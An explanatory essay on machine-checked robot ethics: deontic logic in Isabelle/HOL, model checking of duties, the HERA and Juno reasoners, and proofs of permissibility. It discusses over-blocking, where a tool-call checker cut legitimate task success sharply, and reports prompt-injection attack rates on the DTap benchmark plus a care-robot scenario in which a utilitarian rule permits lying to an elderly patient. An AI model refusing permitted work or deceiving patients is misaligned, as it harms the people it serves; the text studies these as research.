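Standard deontic logic cannot express the "I", the necessity in step 4 or the quantification over purposes in step 3. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined a logic of conditional duty with David Kaplan's logic of context-dependent words such as "I" and "now", and added quantifiers over individuals and properties. They implemented much of this combination in HOL by giving sentences one more argument, so that a sentence is a function of a context, which settles who is speaking, and a world. They defined "a has a right to φ" as "it ought to be that nobody interferes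 with a's having φ".

Combining logics can produce unwanted theorems, so they tested the result with Nitpick. It found a countermodel to "if p, then it ought to be that p", so the combined logic does not share this defect of Mally's system. It also found that necessitation fails for Kaplan's notion of validity, under which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. For example, "I exist" is valid in this sense, but "necessarily, I exist" is not, because no speaker exists necessarily.

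Isabelle then verified Gewirth's argument in steps that correspond to his own, with automated provers filling in the details. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and repaired some minor flaws in the process. The embedding needed only definitions and some axioms about its relations between worlds, whereas encoding this mixture through a calculus would first have required devising inference rules and showing that they were sound.

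The study tests scale in terms of how much the method can express. It doesn't measure how fast a robot could make decisions, because the proof establishes a general principle and no machine used it to assess an action. The conclusion also depends on axioms about goodness and agency that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply. The step from "this is a necessary good for me" to "this ought to be" uses one of these axioms, so philosophers who reject that step now know which formula to dispute.

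### Deep and shallow embeddings

A mistake in the definitions could let a robot prove permissions that the deontic logic does not entail, or keep it from proving ones that the logic does entail. A *faithfulness* proof rules out both errors by showing that a formula is valid in the deontic logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

Logicians used to write proofs of faithfulness on paper. A proof on paper covers only the mathematical definitions, and the file that Isabelle loads may still contain a mistake, so Benzmüller and colleagues recommend running benchmark problems as well. It would be better to have Isabelle prove faithfulness for the file itself.

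The embedding described so far makes that difficult because it is *shallow*. In HOL, O(p → q) is a function on worlds, and the function doesn't record the symbols we used to write it. We therefore can't use Isabelle to state a theorem about all formulas of the deontic logic. A *deep* embedding represents formulas as data, built up from basic sentences with ¬, → and O, and adds a function that gives the truth value of any formula at any world of any model. The encoding of Horty's logic in Athena also treated formulas as objects, but it attached rules of inference to them instead of truth conditions.

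Benzmüller put three embeddings of propositional modal logic side by side in Isabelle:

- a deep one, which copies the textbook definition of truth almost symbol for symbol;
- a heavyweight shallow one, in which a formula is a function of the set of worlds, the relation R, the record of basic sentences and the current world;
- a lightweight shallow one, like the table above, in which a formula is a function of the current world alone and the rest is fixed in the background.

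Benzmüller then had Isabelle prove that the deep and lightweight versions agree, by induction on the structure of formulas. Suppose the two versions agree about p at every world. Both make Op true at a world exactly when p is true at all worlds acceptable from it, so they also agree about Op. The cases for "not" and "if" are just as short, and Isabelle completed each proof automatically once Benzmüller had specified induction. The proof holds for any R, including a serial one, so it covers standard deontic logic.

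The lightweight embedding is the best choice for a robot. Of 38 valid statements, Isabelle's automated provers proved 36 with the lightweight embedding, 34 with the heavyweight one and 33 with the deep one. Benzmüller attributes the difference between the two shallow embeddings, lightweight and heavyweight, to the much longer formulas that the heavyweight one unfolds into. The faithfulness theorems let a designer prove general facts about the logic in the deep embedding and apply them in the lightweight one.

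A realistic policy also needs quantifiers, such as "every patient", which make faithfulness harder to prove. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, July 2026) extends the method to them. The lightweight version reaches individuals through an assignment of one individual to each variable. There are only countably many variables, so if a model has uncountably many individuals, the assignment must leave some out. Benzmüller and Kirchner solved this problem by having Isabelle prove a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, according to which every model contains a countable part (one with countably many individuals and worlds) in which the same formulas are true. An assignment can cover all the individuals in that part. *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (September 2026) extends the method to quantifiers over sets.

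Even with these theorems, people must still compare the deep definition with the textbook by eye, though the task is short. The theorems also don't yet cover the whole LogiKEy library. In *Many Logics, One Methodology* (May 2026), Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto reported machine-checked faithfulness only for propositional and first-order modal logic, and called extending it to other logics a high priority.

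### What completeness means in HOL

Whether HOL's provers can in principle prove everything a policy entails depends on which models are used to define entailment. Suppose a formula begins "for every property of patients". In a *standard* model, every set of patients corresponds to a property, even if no one could describe it. In a *general* model, also called a Henkin model, the quantifier may range over a smaller collection of properties, as long as it includes every property that HOL's expressions can define.

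Every standard model is also a general model, so entailment over general models is the stricter requirement. HOL has sound and complete calculi for entailment over general models, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a calculus for entailment over standard models. When logicians call a prover for HOL complete, they therefore mean complete for general models. Any conclusion it proves also holds in the standard models, but some conclusions that hold in all standard models have no proof.

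Countermodels carry the opposite risk, because a general model could refute a conclusion that holds in every standard model. Benzmüller and colleagues observe that this hasn't been a problem in practice, because the model finders return finite models, and finite models of HOL are always standard.

The distinction doesn't affect the medication policy, because its translation quantifies only over worlds, and the two kinds of entailment coincide for such formulas. It does matter for a rule like Asimov's First Law, which requires a quantifier over states of affairs. In the embedding, a state of affairs is any function from worlds to truth values in the model's collection. This collection includes functions that no formula of deontic logic expresses, such as the one that is true only at w₃.

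A prover may use such a function in a proof. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, constructed a sentence that the embedding proves this way but that fails in a model whose properties are closed only under the operations of the modal language. The problem does not affect propositional and first-order modal logics. It also did not affect the theorems he was checking, from a formalization of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, because each has another proof that avoids these functions. But if overseers write rules about all states of affairs, a proof of permissibility may depend on a proposition that their policy language cannot express.

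### Less expressive hosts

HOL is undecidable, so a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that the translation of a propositional modal formula stays within a decidable part of HOL, where the relation R restricts the quantifiers over worlds. The provers pass such problems to specialized tools. Another option is to choose a less expressive host logic.

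Furbach and colleagues used this approach when they redid the hospital case, with its two robots and four candidate policies, in a description logic called ALC. A description logic defines categories through relations, as in "people all of whose children are doctors". Here the categories contain worlds instead of people, and the relation is acceptability instead of parenthood. Op defines the category of worlds for which p is true in every acceptable world, and Pp defines the category for which p is true in at least one acceptable world.

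The test of Humane-both, the policy that forbids both bad actions, adds two formulas to the rules: the policy itself and P¬best, which means "it is permissible that the best outcome does not occur". The theorem prover Hyper showed that no model satisfies the rules and both formulas together. The best outcome therefore occurs in every acceptable world. This proves that the best outcome ought to occur, but not that it will, because the test doesn't assume that the robots obey.

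Furbach and colleagues put O in front of each formula that assigns an outcome to actions. Without O, a formula such as "when neither robot does its bad action, the outcome is best" would hold only at the actual world and would not constrain the acceptable worlds. In a second version, they moved these formulas to the part of the knowledge base that applies to every world.

For the other three policies, they found that the corresponding formulas are satisfiable. Hyper is a decision procedure for this logic, so each "no" is a definite result. Testing Humane-both took about 2.6 seconds, of which 0.05 seconds was Hyper's reasoning and the rest was translation. The drawback of the simpler host is that duties become impersonal. For example, "Robot R1 ought to see to it that life support continues" becomes "it ought to be that R1 does not terminate life support". The two mean nearly the same thing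 here, because every action in the example already names its robot.

None of these versions represents time, although a robot's duties change as it acts. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) write the acceptability relation into a mostly first-order language for actions and their effects. Something is now obligatory if it is true in every acceptable situation, rather than in every acceptable world. A further axiom determines how each action changes which situations are acceptable. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door then has a duty to get it locked again. Once it has locked the door, it has to notify a manager. A reasoner can translate a question about duties after a series of actions back into a question about the initial situation.

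The method has to preserve seriality through every action, or an agent could end up with no acceptable situation and a duty to do everything. The proof that seriality is preserved assumes that at least one situation always meets the axiom's conditions.

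## How can an agent check an action against a model instead of proving it permissible?

A theorem prover has to establish that a conclusion holds in every model of its premises. Model checking is easier because it only has to compute whether a formula is true in one given model. An agent can build a model of its situation and perform an action only if the formula for "this action is permissible" is true in that model. Designers can also run these checks before they release an agent, to find out what it would do in every situation the model contains.

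In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991), Halpern and Vardi argued for this approach in artificial intelligence. Researchers usually stored an agent's knowledge as a list of formulas, and the agent counted as knowing whatever a prover could derive from the list. Halpern and Vardi proposed representing the knowledge as a semantic model and evaluating formulas in it.

### What a check costs

The procedure that *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives for logics of knowledge also works for duties. The program lists all parts of a formula, putting each part before any larger part that contains it. It then works through the list, marking the worlds where each part is true and using only the marks it has already made. Checking the seven-part formula p → (O(p → q) → Oq) in the medication robot's three-world model takes 21 marks, while a brute-force search for a countermodel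 could go through thousands of models of that size.

Checking a formula against a model generally takes time polynomial in the sizes of both, whereas the standard procedures for deciding what follows from premises take exponential time in the worst case. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), that exponential time is part of the reason few people verified real systems with provers for logics of knowledge. Model checking was already succeeding for logics of time in the early 1990s, and researchers began using it for logics of knowledge too.

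Checking an action against a model moves much of the work into building the model. Every basic sentence is either true or false at each world, so whoever builds the model must settle facts that the agent may not know. For example, the medication robot's permission to wake the nurse came from one arbitrary entry in the table, and a robot that relied on the check would act on that permission. The robot could instead represent its ignorance by including a world for every possibility, but twenty unknown yes-or-no facts can require more than a million (2²⁰) worlds. The procedure also doesn't check the model itself, so a model that isn't serial would go undetected.

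A positive answer shows that a formula is true in the model, but not that the policy entails it. A proof lists its premises, so an overseer can question each one, whereas any detail of a model may have influenced the result of a check. But a check on a finite model always ends with a yes or a no.

### Horty's truth conditions

Standard deontic logic doesn't explain what makes a world acceptable. Horty's logic derives duties from the values of outcomes, which suits machines that already maximize some quantity. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, set out its semantics in order to check the duties of self-driving cars. In the full semantics, paths through time take the place of the possible worlds in Murakami's simplified version:

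- **Moments** form a tree that branches toward the future but never toward the past.
- A **history** is a complete path through the tree, or one way the world could go.
- An agent's **choices** at a moment divide the histories through that moment into groups, one of which its action leaves open.
- The numerical **values** belong to histories.

"The robot will record the dose" may be true on one history through a moment and false on another, so formulas are true or false relative to both a moment and a history. An agent *sees to it that* A if A is true on every history that its action leaves open. A stricter, "deliberative" version also requires A to be false on some other history through the moment. This excludes anything that is true whatever the agent does, such as two and two making four.

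We compare actions while holding fixed the choices of all the other agents. Each combination of those choices is a *state*. Action L is at least as good as action K if, in each state, every history that L leaves open has at least as high a value as every history that K leaves open. L *dominates* K if L is at least as good as K but K is not at least as good as L. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it.

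An agent *ought to see to it that* A if A is true on all the histories that its optimal actions leave open. This definition assumes finitely many actions, which guarantees that at least one is optimal. It must be refined for cases like Murakami's, where an agent can pick any natural number. A model checker computes duties from the values, unlike a prover that uses Murakami's axioms.

### Two choices and two states

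Suppose robot R2 is at a patient's bedside and can give a pain medication now or delay it. Independently, a nurse either looks in on the patient or stays away. Each combination leaves one history, with these values:

| | Nurse looks in | Nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **R2 gives the medication** | 9 | 6 |
| **R2 delays** | 7 | 2 |

Giving the medication is better in both columns (9 against 7, and 6 against 2), so it dominates delaying. "R2 gives the medication" is true on both histories in the top row, so R2 ought to see to it. This obligation holds even on the histories where R2 delays.

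The 7 for delaying is higher than the 6 for giving, but these values belong to different columns, and R2 can't choose the column.

Now suppose that the nurse may give the patient a dose herself and that a double dose is dangerous.

| | Nurse gives a dose | Nurse gives none |
|---|---|---|
| **R2 gives the medication** | 0 | 9 |
| **R2 delays** | 9 | 2 |

Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and permissible. R2 has no duty to give the medication and no duty to delay it. This holds even if R2 is almost certain that the nurse is giving a dose, because the definition does not use probabilities.

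Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, proposed a probabilistic logic that compares the expected values of actions instead. If the nurse gives a dose with probability r, the expected value is 9(1 − r) for giving the medication and 9r + 2(1 − r) for delaying it. These are equal when r is 7/16, so R2 has a duty to give the medication if r is lower and to delay it if r is higher.

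### Cars on a highway

For their work on cars, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe an agent as an automaton, which has finitely many states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a weight on each transition. The weights along a run determine its value. For example, if each weight is the time to a possible collision, the value of a run could be the smallest weight along it. Unrolling the automaton produces a tree of the kind Horty uses. Their algorithm tests whether the agent ought to see to it that A in three steps:

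1. For each available action, compute the best and worst values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard an action if its best value is lower than the worst value of some other action.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether A is true on every run that begins with one of the remaining actions.

The time for the third step grows in proportion to the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula.

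The second step compares whole ranges of values, which fits Horty's definition if the model has only one agent and everyone else is part of the environment. In the first hospital table, the ranges are 6 to 9 for giving the medication and 2 to 7 for delaying it. They overlap, so neither action is ruled out and R2 no longer has its duty. Whether R2 has the duty therefore depends on whether the designer models the nurse as an agent or as part of the environment.

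Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the algorithm to a published controller that lets a car merge onto a highway and leave it again. They found that the car has no duty to avoid collisions, except in the state where it has safely given up on entering. In this logic, an agent has a duty only if it can guarantee the result, and the car otherwise can't guarantee that another driver won't hit it. For a similar rule against hitting the car in front, they suggest avoiding this problem with a weaker duty to refrain from deliberately causing a collision.

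They then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another driver is aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. With the same states and actions but other weights, refusing to yield became an optimal action, and the car lost this duty and gained a permission to drive aggressively. The check shows which duties the designers' weights imply, but not whether the car fulfills them.

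Some positive answers are trivial. In the original model, the car was permitted not to drive defensively on purpose. But every run from the state in question was defensive, so regardless of the weights, the car could not have driven defensively on purpose in the deliberative sense.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that an agent's duty to bring something about later can also lapse before the time comes. Suppose a robot ought to see to it that it is in room 12 a minute from now. If it goes to the pharmacy instead, its best actions a minute later may no longer guarantee that it is in room 12, and a new check will then show no duty to be there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the duty persists if the robot takes an optimal action at the first moment.

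### Agents that learn from rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns a strategy (usually called a "policy" in that field), which assigns an action to each state, by trying to collect as much reward as possible. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the reward for the agent's mission and adds norms as formulas. For example, a home-care robot may earn more reward by finishing its tasks quickly, but a norm requires that breakfast usually follow the shower.

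The norms include probabilities, as in "with a probability of at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". Once a strategy is fixed, a model checker can compute the probability that the robot complies. The algorithm starts with a strategy that satisfies the norm and revises it one state at a time. It considers only actions that pass a test of whether compliance remains likely enough, and switches to the one with the highest expected reward if that is an improvement.

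Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this process ends with a strategy that satisfies the norm and can't be improved by any permitted change in a single state. Such a strategy may still be worse than one that differs in several states, as happened in a test with a robot on a six-state grid. They then let the algorithm choose some actions at random. With the best setting, it found the best strategy for the hazard norm in 42 of 100 runs.

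The proof assumes that every permitted change preserves compliance, but the published test doesn't ensure this. Suppose a robot starts at a charging station, where it earns one point per step, and must reach a patient with probability at least 0.9. Its initial strategy is to go straight to the patient, which always succeeds but earns no further points. The algorithm then tests waiting. After waiting one step, the robot is still at the station, and from there the *current* strategy is certain to reach the patient. Waiting passes the test and earns more, so the algorithm assigns it to the station, and the robot waits there forever. Makarova and Abbas report no such failure in their experiments, and designers can catch one by model checking the final strategy from the initial state.

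Makarova and Abbas also raise a philosophical problem. In Horty's logic, duties follow from values. Here the designers write down the duty first, and nobody specifies the values that are supposed to produce it. For some norms, there may be no way to obtain those values by adding up rewards step by step. Designers would then have to assign values to whole histories, guided only by the norm itself. This is circular and seems to make the values unnecessary.

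### HERA

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that lets a robot check its options against several ethical principles. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", and the team built it into a prototype robot called IMMANUEL. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a Kantian principle and describes the core of HERA as a model checker. The user builds a model of a situation and can then check whether any given formula holds in it.

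A HERA model lists the available actions, their possible consequences, the value of each consequence and what the agent intends by each action. It contains an equation for each consequence that determines when that consequence occurs. Each ethical principle is a formula, and an action is permissible under a principle if its formula is true in the model when the agent takes that action.

- The **utilitarian principle** permits an action if no alternative has a higher total value.
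- The **Pareto principle** permits an action unless some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none.
- The **principle of double effect** accepts bad side effects if the good outweighs them, but forbids bad consequences that the agent intends or uses as a means to good ones.

Lindner and colleagues modelled three dilemmas. In the first, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the second, the crew of a sinking boat can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. In the third, a care robot can get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that the robot will end up in a junkyard if he doesn't.

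| Principle | Divert trolley | Don't divert | Throw overboard | Don't throw | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

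In the model of the lie, the lie causes a false belief (value −1), which causes motivation, which causes exercise, which causes good health (value 5). Lying has a total value of 4, and not lying has a total value of −5, the value of poor health. To apply the principle of double effect, HERA tests whether the false belief is a means to good health. It changes the model so that Mr. Smith doesn't have the false belief, and keeps everything that doesn't depend on the belief the same. His good health then disappears, so the belief was a means to it and the lie is forbidden.

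In the boat case, the same test oddly implies that throwing the heaviest person overboard doesn't cause his death, because he would otherwise drown with everyone else. This helps to explain why the principle of double effect permits the action. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate definitions of causation exist, but consider them unnecessary for their purposes.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that people must build these causal models in advance and that the robot cannot revise them when it encounters something new.

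### The house that stayed put in a fire

Even a simple model can mislead the people who build it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that ran on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. During a fire at night, the house can turn on the lights and try to evacuate people, who can leave only if they can see. Having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10.

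The designers chose the principle of double effect and expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but it did not. People needed the lights to get out, so the lights, which had a negative value, were a means to their safety. The principle forbids such a means even if its value is only slightly negative.

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to treat the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The total value would still be 9, but the electricity use would now be a side effect. The principle also requires the agent to intend something of positive value, and the simplified model they print lists the intended consequence of evacuation as leaving the house, not being safe. Leaving the house has no listed value, so if unlisted values count as zero, designers would have to correct that entry too.

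Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough, since many of them would have missed the problem. They recommend also checking the ethical reasoner itself. Designers can describe scenarios in which the right action is clear, such as a fire at any time of day, and check that the system chooses that action. They can also check that the system applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always picks the least unethical option.

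For the second check, the theory has to rank violations. In 2016, Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues defined an ethical policy for an uncrewed aircraft as a finite set of principles, ordered by how bad it is to violate each one. Later work used Asimov's laws as a test case, with a robot that can intercept a person walking toward danger. A program called a governor compares the robot's possible tasks according to each law.

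The researchers ran the governor in a model checker for Java programs, which explores every possible execution. Under a given law, one task in a pair can be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Three tasks form three pairs, so a single law produces 27 combinations. The researchers checked all combinations for two and three tasks and established, for example, that the governor chose a task that violated the third law, on self-preservation, only when every alternative violated the first or second. The checker ran the governor's actual code rather than a simplified model of it, but the result still depends on the rankings that the governor receives. Dennis and Fisher also note that the result doesn't show whether the people affected would want a robot to follow Asimov's laws.

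## What does acting only on proofs of permissibility guarantee?

An agent that obeys the proof requirement performs an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible. It reasons from a set of premises, Γ, which contains its policy, the general truths of its ontology and the facts about its situation. What the requirement guarantees depends on how three sets of actions relate to one another:

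- *provable permissions*, whose permissibility the calculus derives from Γ;
- *entailed permissions*, whose permissibility is true wherever Γ is true;
- *actual permissions*, which are permissible in the agent's real situation, under the policy that its overseers intend.

If the calculus is sound, every permission provable from Γ is entailed by Γ. If Γ is true in the real situation, every permission it entails actually holds. When both conditions are met, an agent that proves each action permissible before performing it never performs an impermissible action.

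### From proof to permission

A sound calculus never derives a false conclusion from true premises. So if a machine proves from premises Γ that an action is permissible, Γ entails that it is permissible.

A permission that Γ entails is an actual permission if Γ is true of the real situation. To show this, we can represent the real situation as a world in a model whose acceptable worlds are the ones the overseers would accept. The entailed permission is true at every world where Γ is true, so if Γ is true at the world that represents the real situation, the permission is true there too.

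Neither argument works in reverse. Take the medication robot again, with the premises O(p → q) and Op, and the original three-world model, where w₁ is the actual world. Suppose a programmer forgot to enter the distribution axiom.

| Action | Provable? | Entailed? | Actually permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the medication (p) | yes | yes | yes |
| Record the dose (q) | no | yes | yes |
| Wake the nurse (s) | no | no | yes |
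| Withhold the medication (¬p) | no | no | no |

The robot still proves Pp from Op, using the no-conflict axiom. But it can't prove Pq, because it can no longer exclude a duty not to record the dose. The no-conflict axiom excludes only duties to do opposite things, and no two of p, p → q and ¬q are opposites. As before, the permission to wake the nurse holds at w₁ but doesn't follow from the premises.

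Once the programmer restores the axiom, the calculus is complete, and the provable permissions are exactly the entailed ones. It can take a long time to settle whether a calculus is complete. Åqvist left the question open for the logic of conditional duty that Benzmüller and colleagues embedded in HOL, and Parent later proved that the calculus is complete. *A Counterexample to KL1 Completeness and a Complete Disjunctive Calculus* (Presa, D'Asaro and Badino, 2026) shows that a calculus for a logic of Kantian rules is incomplete. Even with a complete calculus, a robot with a time limit finds only some of the proofs. Missing a proof for any of these reasons does not lead the robot to do anything impermissible.

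A false fact can lead the robot to do something forbidden even when its proof is valid. Suppose another policy permits the medication if the patient is not allergic (¬g → Pp) and forbids it otherwise (g → Fp). The database contains ¬g, so the robot proves Pp in one step. If the patient is in fact allergic, the medication is forbidden, but the proof is still valid because Γ entails Pp. The guarantee requires Γ to be true in the real situation, and here it is not. An inconsistent Γ never meets this condition because it is not true in any situation.

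The facts also have to be true when the robot acts, which may be some time after it found the proof. For example, a policy may permit either of two painkillers but forbid giving both. Before the robot gives either one, it can prove that each is permissible. After giving one, it needs a new proof before it gives the other, based on a database that includes the first dose.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built this precaution into a program that checks the calls language-model agents make to software tools, such as a call to issue a refund. The program records an approved call before the tool runs, so if the tool fails to respond, the agent can't repeat a one-time operation on the assumption that nothing happened. A customer's confirmation counts once, for one exact action, and only if the relevant records haven't changed since.

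### Why refusing to act is not always safe

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots to take only permissible actions and to perform their obligatory ones. With a sound calculus and true premises, any duty a robot proves is one it really has. But soundness and true premises don't ensure that the robot can prove all its duties, which it must be able to do to perform them all.

Suppose a patient calls for pain medication and the call never reaches the database. Everything in the database is true, but the robot can't prove that it must go to room 12, so it stays where it is and breaks the ten-minute rule. To prevent this, designers must ensure that Γ contains every fact a duty depends on, that the calculus can derive the duty, that the prover finds the derivation in time, and that the robot then acts on it.

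In standard deontic logic, deleting a formula from Γ never creates a new provable permission. Losing half of its database therefore won't cause a robot to commit a forbidden act because of a bad proof, but it may cause the robot to neglect many of its patients.

Computer security has a similar asymmetry. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that stop a program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of a safety property is evident after finitely many steps. Ruling out more of a program's possible runs never violates such a property, even if the monitor rules out all of them.

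"No user waits longer than ten minutes" is a safety property, but "no user waits forever" is not, because after any finite wait the user might still get a turn. Schneider notes, however, that monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, a monitor can't make a robot meet a deadline, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the robot.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends this analysis to programs that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they happen, and also requires that such a program never interfere with an agent that is complying with the policy. Consider the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the program lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may be interfering with an agent that was about to confirm. Blocking all payments would satisfy the policy, since there would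 be nothing to confirm, but nobody could pay for anything.

Sankar and colleagues measured how refusals affect legitimate tasks as well as attacks. They ran five language models on DTap, a benchmark that mixes legitimate tasks with attempts to trick agents into harmful actions. The agents had permission to read a customer's own records and public data but not to change anything. With these restrictions, the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, the program blocked even patient registration. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, success on them stayed at about 75%.

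Task success fell much less on a customer-service benchmark, where the policies allowed ordinary changes. The checks reduced the number of forbidden calls that agents executed from at least 33 to none, and lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the program also showed agents which rule they had broken and gave them a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%. Agents with hints later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% for agents without hints.

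Designers might try to close the gap by treating inaction as an action, so that the robot also needs a proof that it may wait. In standard deontic logic, at least one of Pp (the robot may act) and P¬p (it may wait) is always true, since every world has an acceptable world and p is either true or false there. But Γ may prove only that one of them is true, without proving which, and the proof requirement then rules out both acting and waiting. The robot has to do one or the other, so designers must choose a default that needs no proof. Waiting is a sensible default when the action is ending life support, but much less so when a patient is in pain. The opposite default, acting unless a prohibition is proved, would let the robot do anything that its prover failed to rule out.

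### What the answers mean in each method

The three methods for checking an action differ in what an engineer or overseer can conclude from their answers.

| | Proof calculus | Semantic embedding | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it returns** | a proof in the deontic logic, or no answer | a proof in the host logic, a countermodel, or no answer | "true" or "false" in one model |
| **When a "yes" is correct** | the calculus is sound and the premises are true | the host prover is sound, the embedding is faithful and the premises are true | the model matches the real situation wherever the formula depends on it |
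| **What a "no" means** | only a separate model finder can justify a "no" | a countermodel shows that the premises don't entail the permission | the action is impermissible in this model |
| **What a timeout means** | nothing about the action | nothing about the action | the model was too large for the time available |
| **What an overseer can inspect** | a derivation about duties and actions | a derivation about worlds, or a countermodel drawn as a graph | the model and the truth value of each part of the formula |

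A "yes" from a semantic embedding is justified if whatever holds in the host logic also holds in the deontic logic, which is half of the faithfulness theorem. The converse matters for duties, because without it a robot could miss permissions and obligations that follow from its policy.

A countermodel to "the robot may wake the nurse" shows only that this permission doesn't follow from the premises. The robot needs a separate proof to establish that waking her is forbidden. A model checker always determines whether the permission holds, but only in the situation that its model describes, which may differ from the robot's own.

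### Proofs about a policy and proofs about an action

Engineers can prove properties of a policy at design time, as with the four hospital queries, when they have hours of computing time and people to read the results. A run-time proof about a single action must be ready while the patient waits.

Some guarantees are possible only at design time. For instance, engineers could try to prove that in every situation the ontology allows, the policy either permits or forbids each of the robot's actions. If they succeeded, no question of permissibility would stay open for lack of a rule. Run-time proofs couldn't establish this even together, because each covers only the situation the robot is in. But a design-time proof can't establish facts about a particular situation, such as that the patient has no allergy.

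Sankar and colleagues combine the two stages by proving at design time that their run-time checker is correct. They write policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. The checker allows a call under four conditions:

1. At least one rule that permits the call applies.
2. The call meets every applicable requirement.
3. No applicable prohibition covers it.
4. No missing or malformed data caused an error in the evaluation.

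The rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring that an agent has looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues also define the rules' meaning in temporal logic, and prove that the checker returns "allow" exactly when this definition is satisfied. Lean verifies the proof when engineers build the policy. While the agent is working, the checker evaluates the rules on the recorded history and current data, much as a model checker would, without constructing proofs.

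Proofs about single actions can be fast too when the rules are this concrete. After the customer-service experiments, Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for corrections to 252 agent requests that had been refused because of a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method for a refund. For 88 of them, Lean found a corrected request and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections because the working system doesn't yet include the search. If it did, each corrected request would still have to pass the ordinary check, since the proof holds only for the data Lean used in the search.

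The theorem about the checker covers an agent only if the checker receives accurate data and every call that matters. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent writes to a customer. In the customer-service and travel tasks on DTap, attacks meant to make the agent write something harmful succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checker and 41.0% without it.

### Proof and testing

Bringsjord and colleagues' distrust of past trials is especially justified for software. Someone who has driven a car for an hour can predict fairly well how it will handle a steep hill. But Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

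The best-known objection to relying on proofs came from the philosopher James Fetzer in 1988. He argued that mathematical proofs can establish facts about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs running on physical machines. In his view, a machine is a causal system, so we can know how it will behave only through experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that verifying programs by proof was impossible in principle.

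Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), agreed that a mathematical model differs from the thing it models, and called the failure to distinguish them the "Fallacy of Identification". Theorems are true of the world if their axioms are, but we usually can't prove that the axioms are. The same is true of all applied mathematics, which still gives us well-justified beliefs. Barwise thought computers were an unusually favorable case, because we build them ourselves and have good reasons to trust our models of them.

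Paulson considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether, and people who verify software don't want to do that. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, still test the proof's assumptions, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its verified functions are the ones users wanted.

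For a robot under the proof requirement, Fetzer's objection applies to the step from entailed to actual permissions, which depends on whether Γ is true. It does not affect the step from provable to entailed permissions, which is pure mathematics. Engineers can find out whether Γ is true only by observation, including tests, but they have a definite list of formulas to test rather than everything the robot might ever do. Barwise's optimism about computers carries over only partly, because nobody designed the patients and the overseers may not have worked out exactly what they want.

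In the customer-service experiments, a language model judge still found policy violations in 88 episodes in which the agents had received hints and the checker had approved every call. Sankar and colleagues audited these episodes and found that the judge was wrong in some of them, such as when it objected to 18 roaming activations for phone lines that really were abroad. Other episodes involved requirements that were missing from the formal policy. In others, the program that simulated the customer's confirmation screen had recorded a confirmation incorrectly, so the checker had applied its rules correctly to a false fact.

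## Can an action be proved permissible when the policy lists only prohibitions?

A formal policy can contain only prohibitions, with no permissions or requirements. Suppose a hospital gives its robot only two rules, "do not harm" and "do not deceive", and a patient asks for a glass of water. Fetching the water would neither harm nor deceive anyone, but the robot cannot prove from these rules that fetching it is permitted.

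We can write the rules as O¬h and O¬d, where h is "the robot harms someone" and d is "the robot deceives someone". Let f be "the robot fetches water". A countermodel needs only one world, acceptable from itself, at which h, d and f are all false. Both rules are true there, but Pf is false because f is false at the only acceptable world. Since the calculus is sound, it cannot prove Pf from the two rules.

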